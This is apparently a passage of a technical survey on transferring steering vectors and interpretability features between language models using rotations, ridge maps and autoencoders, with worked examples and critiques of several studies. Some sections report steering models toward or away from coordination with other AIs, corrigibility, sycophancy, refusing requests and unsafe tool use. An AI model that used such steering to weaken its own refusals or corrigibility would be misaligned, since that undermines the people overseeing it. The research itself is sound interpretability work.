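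*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* computes, for each word, the vector in a model's hidden state that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. The inner product of the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" then predicts how much steering toward "dog" also raises the tendency to produce "puppy". If two models have the same Gram matrix for these vectors, steering toward a word should therefore have the same side effects in both. When 17 language models were steered toward 300 words, each with its own vectors, the measured side effects agreed only moderately between families, with a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.51.

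### A worked example

In this example, the source model has width 2, and its activations on three paired inputs, or anchors, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which already average to zero. The target model has width 3 and contains a rotated copy of the source space, with the first axis along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the second along (0, 0, 1). In a second version of the target, the first axis is also stretched to three times its length.

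| Source anchor | Rotated target | Rotated and stretched target |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.6, −0.8, −1) | (−1.8, −2.4, −1) |

For the rotated target, the cross-product matrix C has rows (1.2, 0.6), (1.6, 0.8) and (1, 2), and its singular values are 3 and 1. The squared entries of X and of Y each sum to 4, so the error is 4 + 4 − 2(3 + 1) = 0. The formula UVᵀ gives the matrix with columns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the embedding that generated the data.

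In the stretched target, the squared length of the first anchor grows from 1 to 9 while that of the second stays at 1, so no single scale factor can make the Gram matrices match. Along the target's two embedded axes, C now has rows (6, 3) and (1, 2). The best rotation for this 2 × 2 matrix turns the plane by the angle whose tangent is (1 − 3)/(6 + 2) = −¼, or about −14 degrees. The correct angle is zero, so the fit is off by about 14 degrees.

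The error for a given direction can be larger or smaller than 14 degrees. The direction (1, −1) should map to (3, −1) along the embedded axes, but the fitted rotation sends it to about (0.73, −1.21). The cosine between them is 0.76, an error of 41 degrees. About 27 degrees of this arise because a rotation cannot stretch an axis, and the other 14 come from the tilt in the fit. The direction (1, 1), along which the anchors spread most, is off by only about 13 degrees. The fit favours the directions in which the paired inputs vary, and a concept direction may not be one of them.

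The average fit hides most of this. With the best scale factor, the rotation explains 85% of the variance in the stretched target. The Procrustes similarity Σₖ sₖ / (‖X‖‖Y‖), another common measure, is the square root of that fraction, 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports an average similarity of 0.77 between the word vectors of language models from different families, which corresponds to about 59% of the variance. Shuffling the words to mismatch the pairs still gave 0.40. With thousands of coordinates, a rotation can partly fit almost any data, so a similarity score should be compared with a shuffled baseline. The models in each pair were of similar size, so the 0.77 isn't an estimate for transfer from a small model to a large one.

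### Models of unequal width

The derivation relied on Q preserving every length. A matrix with orthonormal columns does this when mapping from a narrow model to a wider one, so UVᵀ is the exact least-squares solution, as it is for equal widths.

When mapping from the wide model to the narrow one, no matrix can preserve every length. The nearest equivalent has orthonormal rows (QQᵀ = I). It rotates a subspace of the wide model's space into the narrow model's space and discards everything perpendicular to that subspace. The term ‖XQᵀ‖², the variance that Q keeps, now depends on Q. UVᵀ still maximises the sum of inner products, but that is no longer the same as minimising the squared error. Ten Berge and Knol (1984), in *Orthogonal Rotations to Maximal Agreement for Two or More Matrices*, treat these as separate problems. The two problems coincide if the wide model's states have equal variance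 in every direction, which hidden states generally don't.

A simplified version of an example from Ten Berge and Knol shows what can go wrong. Suppose the wide model's states are (2t, 0), so its second coordinate never varies, and the narrow model's single coordinate is t. The decomposition gives Q = (1, 0), which maps (2t, 0) to 2t, twice the right value. The least-squares solution is Q = (½, √¾), which maps (2t, 0) to exactly t. It halves the first coordinate by putting most of its unit length on the coordinate that never varies. When used to transfer concept directions, this map would give the meaningless direction (0, 1) a length of 0.87 and the meaningful direction (1, 0) a length of only 0.5. With a scale factor of ½, Q = (1, 0) also fits perfectly, and it maps the meaningless direction to zero.

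The least-squares problem also has no closed form in general. Ten Berge and Knol describe an iterative method by Green and Gower that pads the narrow data with extra columns, solves the equal-width problem, replaces the padding with the corresponding columns of the rotated wide data, and repeats. Each round improves the fit, but the method can stop before reaching the best one. In the example above, if the padding starts as zeros, the method stays at Q = (1, 0). In two of Ten Berge and Knol's tests, covering 34 data sets, a start based on the wide data's least variable directions always found the best fit, while random starts needed repeating on four of the sets. Those matrices had at most eight columns, so the results are weak evidence for models with thousands of coordinates.

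Three simpler approaches avoid the iteration, and two of them turn out to be the same.

Zero-padding adds columns of zeros to the narrower data until the widths match, fits an ordinary square rotation, and then drops the coordinates that correspond to the padding. The padding is harmless here because the rotation comes afterwards, unlike when a concept direction is padded just to copy it across. Ten Berge and Knol note that the result is the same as taking UVᵀ from the thin singular value decomposition, which keeps only as many singular vectors as the narrower width allows.

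When going from wide to narrow, UVᵀ minimises the error of the square rotation in the padded version, which is the mismatch in the coordinates that are kept plus all the variance sent to those that are discarded. Least squares alone ignores the discarded variance, so in the example it could move much of the useful coordinate's variance into the discarded coordinate. For each unit of t², Q = (1, 0) has a mismatch of 1 and discards nothing, while Q = (½, √¾) has no mismatch but discards 3.

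The remaining approach reduces the wide model to its leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and then fits a square rotation between spaces of equal width. The fit is an exact least-squares solution within the reduced space, but the reduction ignores the other model. Suppose the wide model has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the narrow model represents only the second. Principal component analysis keeps the first coordinate and discards the second, so the two spaces have nothing in common for the rotation to match. The thin decomposition ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the other model, so it keeps the second coordinate.

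*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses the thin decomposition for all its rotations. This decomposition is also convenient because swapping the two models transposes C, so the reverse map is Qᵀ and a single fit gives both maps.

### How many pairs fix the map

After centring, n paired inputs span at most n − 1 dimensions, so determining the rotation for every direction in a source model of width d takes at least d + 1 pairs, or 769 for the smallest GPT-2. That many suffice for noise-free data in general position. But real hidden states vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others, so the rotation stays poorly determined in the low-variance directions even with many more pairs.

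With fewer pairs, some singular values of C are zero. If the decomposition drops them, the map sends every direction outside the paired data to zero. If it keeps them, numerical software fills in the missing directions arbitrarily and gives no warning. With 101 pairs in 768 dimensions, the data determine the map only on a subspace that contains, on average, 13% of a random direction's squared length. The share is usually larger for concept directions, provided the paired texts vary in the concept.

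A rotation can be usable even when it is fitted on far fewer pairs than the spaces have coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fitted rotations between language models and image classifiers trained without text, using fewer than 600 class names as pairs, although many of the language models are thousands of coordinates wide. When vectors for 120 other classes were rotated from one model into the other, they moved the output toward the intended class in all 437 pairs of models, in both directions, but with only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. The shortage of class names and the difference between images and text may each explain part of that loss.

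A perfect fit on a small sample is evidence that the two spaces are similar if the map is restricted to rotations, but almost no evidence if it can be any linear map. A rotation can fit ten matched pairs of points perfectly only if all 45 distances between the points in one model equal the corresponding distances in the other.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The most direct test of the assumption compares networks that should be as similar as possible. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted rotations between transformers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The smaller experiment used a two-layer network of width 64 with about 104,000 parameters, trained on sequences of brackets to track how deeply they nest and whether they close correctly. The larger used nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model of width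 512.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one network and applied it, unchanged, to the hidden states of another. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. It was below zero at every internal point of the toy network and from the third of Pythia's six layers onward. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two networks' states on one batch of text, used it to rotate the second network's states into the first one's coordinates, and applied the same autoencoder again. Explained variance rose to between 0.976 and 0.990 in the toy network, within 0.025 of what the autoencoder achieved on the network it was trained on, and to between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

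This is good evidence that a rotation can match the overall shape of the two sets of hidden states, but weaker evidence that it matches individual features. In the toy network, random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score requires little more than variance in the right directions. McCann also ran a stricter test, checking whether each dictionary feature was active on the same inputs in both networks. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. In the toy network it reached 0.27 to 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 within a single network. The rotation therefore recovers a good part of the features' behaviour but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

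McCann also makes a stronger claim, that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from rotations drawn uniformly at random. The evidence is that their distance from the identity matrix is almost exactly √(2d), the value expected of a random rotation, and that their eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post about the work, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim in particular. The two tests don't establish randomness, because a matrix that shifts every coordinate along by one place passes both. McCann rules out permutations like that one separately, but not other structured rotations. The claim is also hard to reconcile with another result. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of matching features in two Pythia networks had an average cosine above 0.9, whereas a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave them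 nearly perpendicular. Autoencoders that start from the same random weights and whose decoders barely move during training would produce such a match, whatever the networks had learned.

The steering experiments show that copying vectors between networks without rotation fails, but they don't show that rotation helps. McCann took vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia network and added them unrotated to the others. The vectors changed the other networks' output distributions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original network's. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of this change but not its direction, so the results show a larger disturbance, not the inverted effect McCann describes. The paper's abstract claims that a rotation transfers steering vectors, but the LessWrong post lists the improvement from rotating them as a prediction.

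None of this tests transfer between models of different sizes. McCann compared each network only with one of the same width and depth, and two copies of one architecture trained on the same data should be much more likely to share their geometry than a small model and a large one.

### Comparing inputs to anchors instead of fitting a map

Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, rely on the same assumption but don't compute a rotation. They choose a set of anchor inputs, run them through both models, and describe every other input by its cosine similarities to the anchors. With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's space doesn't change these cosines. If two models differ only in those ways, their lists are identical, and a classifier trained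 on one model's lists works on the other's. The method still needs paired inputs, because both models must process the same anchors.

It also fails when a rotation would fail. In the worked example, a source state at (1, −1) has cosines of 0.71, −0.71 and 0 with the three anchors. The cosines are the same in the rotated target, but in the stretched target they are 0.95, −0.32 and −0.80. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* cites Moschella and colleagues among the work showing that encoders differ mainly by maps that preserve angles. Under such maps, the lists of cosines would agree.

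The approach suits probes better than steering vectors. A probe trained on cosines can score the target model's states directly. Steering requires a vector in the target model's own coordinates, which must be solved for from the list of cosines, whereas the fitted rotation would have supplied it directly.

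## Free linear maps and transfer from small to large models

A rotation fails when one model stretches a direction that the other doesn't. A free linear map can reproduce the stretch because it can be any matrix that predicts the target model's states well. Most experiments that transfer concept directions from small language models to large ones use such a map.

### The ridge solution

Let the centred hidden states again form the rows of X and Y. Ridge regression finds the matrix M that minimises

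Σᵢ ‖Mxᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

where λ sets the penalty on large entries of M. Setting the derivative to zero gives M(XᵀX + λI) = YᵀX, and therefore

M = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

The offset is b = ȳ − Mx̄, as it is for a rotation. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. YᵀX is the cross-product matrix C from the Procrustes solution. Procrustes uses only the singular vectors of C, whereas ridge regression uses all of C and corrects for how much the source states vary in each direction.

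The method assumes that target states can be predicted linearly from source states, but it assumes nothing about lengths or angles. With λ = 0, a perfect fit requires only that any weights aᵢ that make Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ zero also make Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ zero. This condition is much weaker than equal Gram matrices, and with too few pairs almost any two models meet it. The assumption can hold from source to target without holding from target to source.

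In the worked example from the previous section, the target model embeds the source space and stretches its first axis by a factor of three. The best rotation sent the direction (1, −1) 41 degrees away from the correct direction. Least squares recovers the stretched embedding exactly from the same three anchors, so it sends (1, −1) to (3, −1) along the embedded axes.

A positive λ shrinks the map most in the directions where the source states vary least. Along a principal direction with singular value s, ridge regression keeps s²/(s² + λ) of the least-squares result. In the example, the squared singular values are 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1), so λ = 1 keeps three quarters of the result along the first direction and half along the second. This uneven shrinkage also changes the direction of a vector that mixes the two. The source vector (1, 0) should go to (3, 0) along the embedded axes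 but goes to about (1.88, 0.13), which is 4 degrees off. Rescaling a transferred steering vector corrects its length but not this tilt toward high-variance directions. But the penalty also suppresses noise in directions that the paired inputs barely cover. The usual choice of λ is the value that best predicts pairs left out of the fit.

### How far a small model can reach

M has one column per source coordinate, so all transferred vectors lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the source model's width. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B a width of 3,584, so any linear map from the first to the second leaves at least 1,280 dimensions uncovered. A random direction in the larger space has on average 64% of its squared length inside a given 2,304-dimensional subspace, so its cosine similarity with the closest vector the map could produce would be about 0.80.

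A real concept direction could lie entirely inside that subspace or mostly outside it. More fitting data doesn't remove this limit. A good fit doesn't rule out a problem either, because a map can explain most of the variance in the target states and still miss a direction along which they vary little.

The limit also exposes a gap in one argument for linear maps. Bello and colleagues suppose that models trained on similar data share one large feature space, and that each model's hidden state is a linear image of a common state z. Ignoring offsets, this gives h_A = Pz and h_B = Qz. They recover z from h_A with the pseudo-inverse P⁺ and conclude that h_B = QP⁺h_A. But z has more coordinates than h_A, so P⁺Pz returns only the part of z that the small model keeps. The conclusion holds if h_B does not depend on the rest of z, or if the rest is a linear function of the part that the small model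 keeps. Otherwise the map is an approximation, and it fails where the large model represents something that the small one does not.

The least-squares map M is unique when the source states span the source space, which they fail to do if the inputs are too few or too alike. Bello and colleagues also say that the map may not be unique when the source model is narrower than the target, but the target's width does not affect uniqueness for least squares.

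### What cross-entropy training determines

An invertible linear map can change a language model's final vectors without changing its probabilities. Conversely, under certain conditions, the final vectors of two models with the same probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear map. This property is called linear identifiability, and Roeder and colleagues (2021) proved it for a broad class of models.

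The proof is short for language models. Let f(x) be the final hidden state for a text x and g(y) the vector for a next word y, so that the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Comparing y with a fixed reference word y₀ removes the constant of proportionality:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If models A and B give the same probabilities, the left side is the same in both. Let d be the width of model B, and choose d words whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent in that model. Stack these vectors as the rows of G_B, and the same words' difference vectors in model A as the rows of G_A. Then G_A f_A(x) = G_B f_B(x) for every text, so

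f_B(x) = G_B⁻¹G_A f_A(x)

The matrix G_B⁻¹G_A doesn't depend on the text, so a single linear map converts every final hidden state. The map is invertible if the models have the same width and the states f_B(x) span the whole space.

The theorem therefore needs identical probabilities, enough variety among the words and enough variety among the texts. Two models of different widths can't meet all three conditions. A model's log-probability differences form a table with one row per text and one column per word. When both the texts and the words are varied enough, the table's rank equals the model's width, so models of widths 2,304 and 3,584 can't produce the same table.

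Similar probabilities do not guarantee a close linear relation either. If the two models' log-probability differences disagree by a vector e(x), the linear relation is off by G_B⁻¹e(x), which can be large in directions where the word vectors hardly differ. Cross-entropy also gives little weight to rare words, so two models can have nearly the same loss but assign those words very different log-probabilities. The theorem covers only the last hidden state, whereas steering usually takes place in earlier layers.

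Reizinger and colleagues (2025) assume that a particular process generates the data, and conclude that a classifier trained with cross-entropy recovers the hidden variables of that process up to a linear map. If real data follow the assumed process, two such classifiers would also match each other up to a linear map.

Neither result guarantees a linear map between the middle layers of a small language model and a large one. Experiments have to establish whether a useful one exists, and the conclusions they can support depend heavily on the data used to fit the map.

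### Fitting on the concept's own texts

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report the closest match between transferred and native vectors. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are similar in size, and two of the three pairings cross families. For each concept, they computed a steering vector in the source model from contrasting texts and fitted a least-squares map on the same texts. They tested seven concepts with 50 multiple-choice questions each and measured the probability of the answer that matches the concept.

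| Concept and target model | No steering | Native vector | Transferred vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs, Llama 2 | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1%, 75.0% |
| Corrigibility, Llama 2 | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Preferring immediate rewards, Qwen2 | 49.0% | 67.6% | 66.6%, 67.7% |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 | 33.3% | 32.8% | 32.7%, 33.0% |

The 42 transferred vectors cover seven concepts and three target models, with two sources for each target. All of them gave probabilities within 2.1 percentage points of the native vector's. Transfer even reproduced the native vector's failures, as the last row shows.

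This agreement is mostly a consequence of the algebra. Suppose there are n texts, half of them with the concept, and let z be the column of labels, with 1 for texts that show it and −1 for the others. The source vector is (2/n)Xᵀz and the native target vector is (2/n)Yᵀz. If Ŷ is the table of target states that the map predicts, the transferred vector is (2/n)Ŷᵀz, so the native vector differs from it by

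(2/n)(Y − Ŷ)ᵀz

With fewer texts than source coordinates, least squares generally fits the target states exactly, so Ŷ = Y and the transferred and native vectors are identical, even if the models have nothing in common. With more texts, the least-squares errors are still uncorrelated with every linear function of the source states. The two vectors are therefore still identical if a linear probe in the source model can reproduce the labels exactly, and usually close if it can nearly do so. Fitting the map this way also requires the target model's states on the labelled texts, which would have given the native vector directly.

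When Huang and colleagues replaced the fitted map with a random matrix, most of the probabilities moved to around 50%. This shows that an arbitrary vector doesn't have the same effect, but not that the models share any structure.

The four remaining concepts are slightly more informative. Their steering vectors are the first principal components of the differences between paired texts, so the transferred and native vectors can differ even when the fit is exact. On a ten-point scale for happiness, Llama 2's answers scored 5.6 without steering, 8.5 with the native vector, and 9.2 and 8.9 with the two transferred vectors. But when the fit is exact, the transferred vector is still a weighted sum of the target model's own differences, with weights computed in the source model.

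Huang and colleagues also report that a map fitted on one concept's texts can transfer the vector for another concept. This tests the map because the first concept's texts don't determine the second concept's vector. They also claim that vectors from a small model can steer a larger one, but only within one family, from a 0.5B Qwen model to Qwen2 7B. That claim needs the same test, since a map fitted on a concept's own texts would transfer its vector by algebra alone, whatever the model sizes.

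### Fitting on the vocabulary

Lee and colleagues fitted their map without running any text through the models. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final hidden state with that token's unembedding vector. Because the models share a vocabulary, each token's unembedding vector in the source model can be paired with its unembedding vector in the target. They sampled 100,000 tokens, fitted a least-squares map from the source vectors to the target vectors, and applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers.

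They transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, from Llama 3 1B and 3B to Llama 3 8B. They then plotted the 8B model's probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour against the vector's strength, for both the transferred vector and the model's own. In most cases the two curves followed similar trends. They also transferred vectors between the four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted them to make the models' continuations of 1,199 prompts less toxic. This usually reduced toxicity about as much as subtracting the receiving model's own vector. Each experiment used models from a single family.

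The map can be any matrix, but applying it to steering vectors assumes that it preserves angles. An unembedding vector is a probe, because multiplying it with a hidden state gives a score, so a map fitted on unembedding vectors follows the rule for transforming probes. It is safe to use on steering vectors only if the rule for transforming them is the same, which requires the map to be a rotation, up to uniform scaling.

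Lee and colleagues justify the step differently. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the final hidden state makes that token more likely, and much of a vector added at an earlier layer persists in the residual stream to the final layer. On this view, a steering vector is roughly a sum of unembedding vectors. The map replaces each one with the target model's vector for the same token, which explains why the intended tokens become more likely. But the side effects on other tokens carry over only if the inner products between tokens' vectors agree in the two models, as in the example of "dog" and "puppy".

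The cosines between token vectors appear to agree across model sizes in the families that Lee and colleagues steered. They compared these cosines for 20,000 tokens and found high correlations across most sizes of GPT-2 and across the unembeddings of Llama 3. The correlations were low in Gemma 2, which they did not steer. Bello and colleagues used Gemma 2, but maps fitted on hidden states don't depend on this agreement.

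### Fitting on text unrelated to the concept

Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using general text rather than examples of the concepts to be transferred. The text was ten million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection, with some chat conversations added for the instruction-tuned versions. They then steered the 9B model with its own vectors and with vectors mapped from the 2B model on 13 multiple-choice tasks about traits such as openness, narcissism and a preference for immediate rewards.

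For each question, they measured how much the steered model preferred one answer over the other and correlated these preferences between the two kinds of steering. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the tasks, with a mean of 0.88. A high correlation does not by itself show good transfer, because the same 9B model answers the same questions in both cases. At zero steering strength the correlation would be exactly 1, and a weak vector unrelated to the concept could also leave it high. Without a random vector for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the 0.88 comes from steering. Their formula also adds the map's offset to the transferred vector, although the offset cancels when mapping a difference between two states.

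A more direct test used a vector that affects whether the instruction-tuned models decline certain requests. The transferred and native vectors had similar effects across a range of strengths, although each point averages only 15 responses. Chen and colleagues got much less consistent results with the same pair of models, finding that transfer worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

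Bello and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker than it seems. They took the decoder matrices of sparse autoencoders for the two models, each with 16,384 features, and used least squares to predict the 2B matrix from the 9B matrix. The error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But feature vectors in sparse autoencoders usually have length 1, which would give the 2B matrix a total norm of √16,384 = 128. An error of 114 then leaves 79% of the squared norm unexplained. A regression with 3,584 predictors and 16,384 rows would explain about 22% by chance, so the fit is no better than chance. The random matrices could have larger errors simply because their entries are larger. The comparison also assumes that features with the same number in the two autoencoders correspond, but the autoencoders were trained separately and nothing in their training ensures this.

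#### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested transfer over the widest range of sizes. The direction comes from Qwen3-1.7B and makes the model double-check itself less often when solving a maths problem. Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns a hidden state into a written explanation and the other turns the explanation back into a hidden state. Vitenko edited the explanations at 35 points in one solution so that they no longer predicted doubt, then averaged the resulting changes in the hidden state into a single vector.

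For each of three larger Qwen3 models, Vitenko fitted a ridge map on about 46,700 paired token positions from web documents and maths solutions, then inserted the vector into the larger model at paragraph breaks. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved on 400 maths questions; negative values mean longer answers. The last column comes from 128 harder competition problems.

| Model | Mapped vector | Native difference of means | Mapped random vector | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy change, hard problems |
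|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2 | – | – | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9 | 26.7 | −6.6 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 30.2 | 25.9 | −7.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 35.1 | – | −3.5 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The 1.7B row uses the original vector, without mapping. The random-vector result for the 235B model comes from a separate set of development questions.

The random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the savings depend on the direction. But the savings are similar at every size partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each model to bring its savings on development questions as close as possible to the source model's, within limits on accuracy and overlong answers. The results therefore show that the direction can produce this effect in a model with almost 140 times as many parameters, but not that a given strength has the same effect at every size.

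The two columns use different kinds of vector, so they also don't show that the mapped vector beats the native one. Vitenko did compare vectors of the same kind in the 8B model. A difference-of-means vector from the 1.7B model cut token use by 22.0% after mapping, and the 8B model's own cut it by 26.7%, so transfer kept 82% of the effect.

The maps lose a lot of information about the larger models. When Vitenko converted hidden states of the 8B model into the 1.7B model's space and back, the result explained only 58% of their variance, after scaling each state to length 1. The figure for the 30B-A3B model was 69%. A map can evidently preserve a direction while losing much of the rest of the state. The accuracy loss on hard problems also appears in the source model, so it is probably caused by the direction itself and not by the transfer.

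#### Uneven transfer to larger siblings

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found much less regular results. They transferred a direction related to unsafe tool use (a tool is external software that a language model can call) from Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, from Ministral-3-8B to 14B and from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B. Each pair again comes from one family.

They had only 1,024 paired inputs for each fit, all harmless requests. To compensate, they reduced each model's states to their leading principal components, fitted a ridge map between the components, and converted the result back into the larger model's coordinates. The number of components limits the rank of the map. The largest number they tried, 256, did best on validation data for all three pairs, so a higher rank might have predicted the states better.

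Such a map transfers only the part of a direction that lies along the retained components. In the table, "direction kept" is that part's share of the direction's squared length, and "map error" is the share of variance the map leaves unexplained on new inputs. The other columns give the percentage-point change in how often the larger model showed the behaviour when the direction was used to increase or decrease it.

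| Pair | Direction kept | Map error | Up, transferred | Up, native | Down, transferred | Down, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | 24% | 0.33 | +76.0 | +0.9 | – | – |
| Ministral-3 8B → 14B | 59% | 0.25 | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B → 70B | 42% | 0.60 | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 | −29.9 |

Qwen has no entries for pushing down because its development data contained no cases of the behaviour to reduce.

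Neither measure of the map's quality predicts how well the direction steers. The Qwen map kept only 24% of the direction, a cosine of about 0.49 between the original vector and the part that went through the map, yet the transferred vector had the largest effect. The most extreme contrasts between transferred and native vectors also reflect different strengths, because Bonás and colleagues tuned the two separately. The transferred Qwen vector had twice the strength of the native one.

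At equal strength, the results are more moderate. In Ministral, the transferred vector had 49% of the native effect when pushing up and 73% when pushing down, and in Llama it had 117% when pushing down. The three pairs show no size at which transfer stops working, and the largest, with a ninefold increase in parameters, gave one of the strongest results.

The controls leave some doubt about what the Llama map transferred. Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points in any of the larger models. But a direction computed in the 70B model from shuffled labels raised the behaviour by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the transferred vector at the same strength. So part of the increase doesn't depend on having identified the right concept. When the vectors were used to reduce the behaviour, the transferred one lowered it by 35.2 points and the shuffled one by 17.6. The reduction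 from the transferred vector ranges from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on which language model judges the responses.

### Non-linear maps

An autoencoder can replace the matrix with a small neural network, which compresses the source state and expands the result into a target state:

F(h) = Dφ(Eh + a) + c

Here E and D are matrices, a and c are offsets, and φ is a non-linear function applied to each coordinate. Such a map can capture relations between two models that a matrix can't, but it doesn't turn a steering vector v into a single vector, because adding v to a source state h moves the mapped state by F(h + v) − F(h), which depends on h. Applying F to v directly doesn't solve this, because v is a difference between states and may look nothing like the states F was trained on.

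One consistent way to steer with a non-linear map uses a second map G from target to source. It converts the target state to the source space, measures there what adding v would do, and adds only that change:

h_B′ = h_B + F(G(h_B) + v) − F(G(h_B))

If F is affine with matrix M, this reduces to h_B + Mv, the ordinary rule for steering vectors. Otherwise the added vector varies from token to token, and computing it requires running both maps each time, but the rank limit is less restrictive. For small v, the change at any one state still lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than the source model's space, but that subspace can differ between states, so changes across many states can cover more of the target space.

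Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, mainly used an autoencoder. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with affine maps, and trained their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. Bello and colleagues got better results with an affine map fitted on general text. The two studies differ in both the kind of map and the fitting data, so they don't settle whether transfer needs a non-linear map. If an autoencoder succeeded where every affine map failed, that would show that the source model's states contain the information needed to steer the target, but the concept would not correspond to one fixed direction in both models.

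## Rotation against free linear map: what the constraint costs and gains

Every rotation is a linear map, so unpenalised least squares fits the training data at least as well as any rotation. On new inputs, the free map can do better if the true relation between the two networks includes stretching, or worse if it has fitted noise. Two studies on language models seem to contradict each other. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) found the rotation far better than linear regression, while *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow) found ridge regression slightly better than the rotation.

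### Mapping labelled features into eight models

Puri and colleagues wanted to interpret a new model without training and labelling a sparse autoencoder for it. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, whose 16,384 features already had automatically generated labels, and mapped these features into eight models, including GPT-2 and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Both maps were fitted on 500,000 sentences run through both models. Each sentence supplies one row of X and one row of Y. The row of X holds the highest value each feature reached on any token of the sentence, and the row of Y holds the same maximum for each coordinate of the target model's activations. Linear regression finds the matrix M that best predicts Y from X, and the rotation is the best such matrix with orthonormal rows. A concept is a vector q with a 1 for each relevant feature, and multiplying q by M gives a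 direction in the target model.

In one test, they mapped 100 single features and ranked another 500,000 sentences by how closely the target model's activations matched each mapped direction. The sentences that activate the feature in Gemma should rank highest. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.046 for a random one, was 0.36 to 0.49 for the rotation and 0.13 to 0.23 for regression.

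They also tried to find individual neurons in Llama from descriptions of what activates them. For each of 454 neurons, a language model wrote 20 sentences matching its description, and they used the average of Gemma's features over those sentences as q. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. The rotation scored 0.97 and regression 0.03, barely above the 0.015 expected by chance.

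The steering experiments used ten topics, such as gardening and video games, and a language model judged whether each generated text was on topic. Each method's score was the increase in the share of on-topic texts, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. At single layers, the rotation scored 24% to 55%, while regression scored 3% to 7%, about as low as random directions.

Puri and colleagues compared rotated steering vectors with native ones. They computed mean differences for the same topics in Llama itself and in Gemma's features, then rotated the Gemma vectors into Llama. Over five layers, the rotated vectors averaged 32.2 points and the native ones 37.8. The native vectors led by 14 points at layer 19, but the rotated ones did slightly better at layer 3. A text can be on topic just by using a few typical words, so these results may not extend to concepts such as truthfulness.

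### Mapping word vectors between models of similar size

Murphy and Brostow map a different kind of vector. They start from a word's unembedding vector u, which gives the word's score at the final layer. For an earlier layer, they compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to the hidden state there changes the final hidden states at that position and later ones. Averaging it over many positions in ordinary text gives a matrix J, and the word's vector at the earlier layer is

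v = Jᵀu

Adding a small displacement δ at that layer changes the word's score, on average, in proportion to v·δ, so v points in the direction that raises the score fastest.

They grouped 17 models from five families by size, at about 1B, 3B, 8B and 13B parameters. Within each group, they paired models from different families in both directions, which gave 56 pairs. For each pair, they fitted a rotation and a ridge map on 6,000 words and tested both on 300 other words that shared no stem with the first set.

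Their main measure compares the side effects of the mapped vector with those of the target model's own vector. They steered the target model toward a test word with each vector, recorded how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of changes. In the middle layers, the correlation was 0.85 for ridge and 0.78 for the rotation. In late layers, it was 0.78 for ridge and 0.72 for the rotation. The rotation therefore achieved 92% of ridge's correlation at both depths, but this doesn't mean it achieved 92% of ridge's steering effect.

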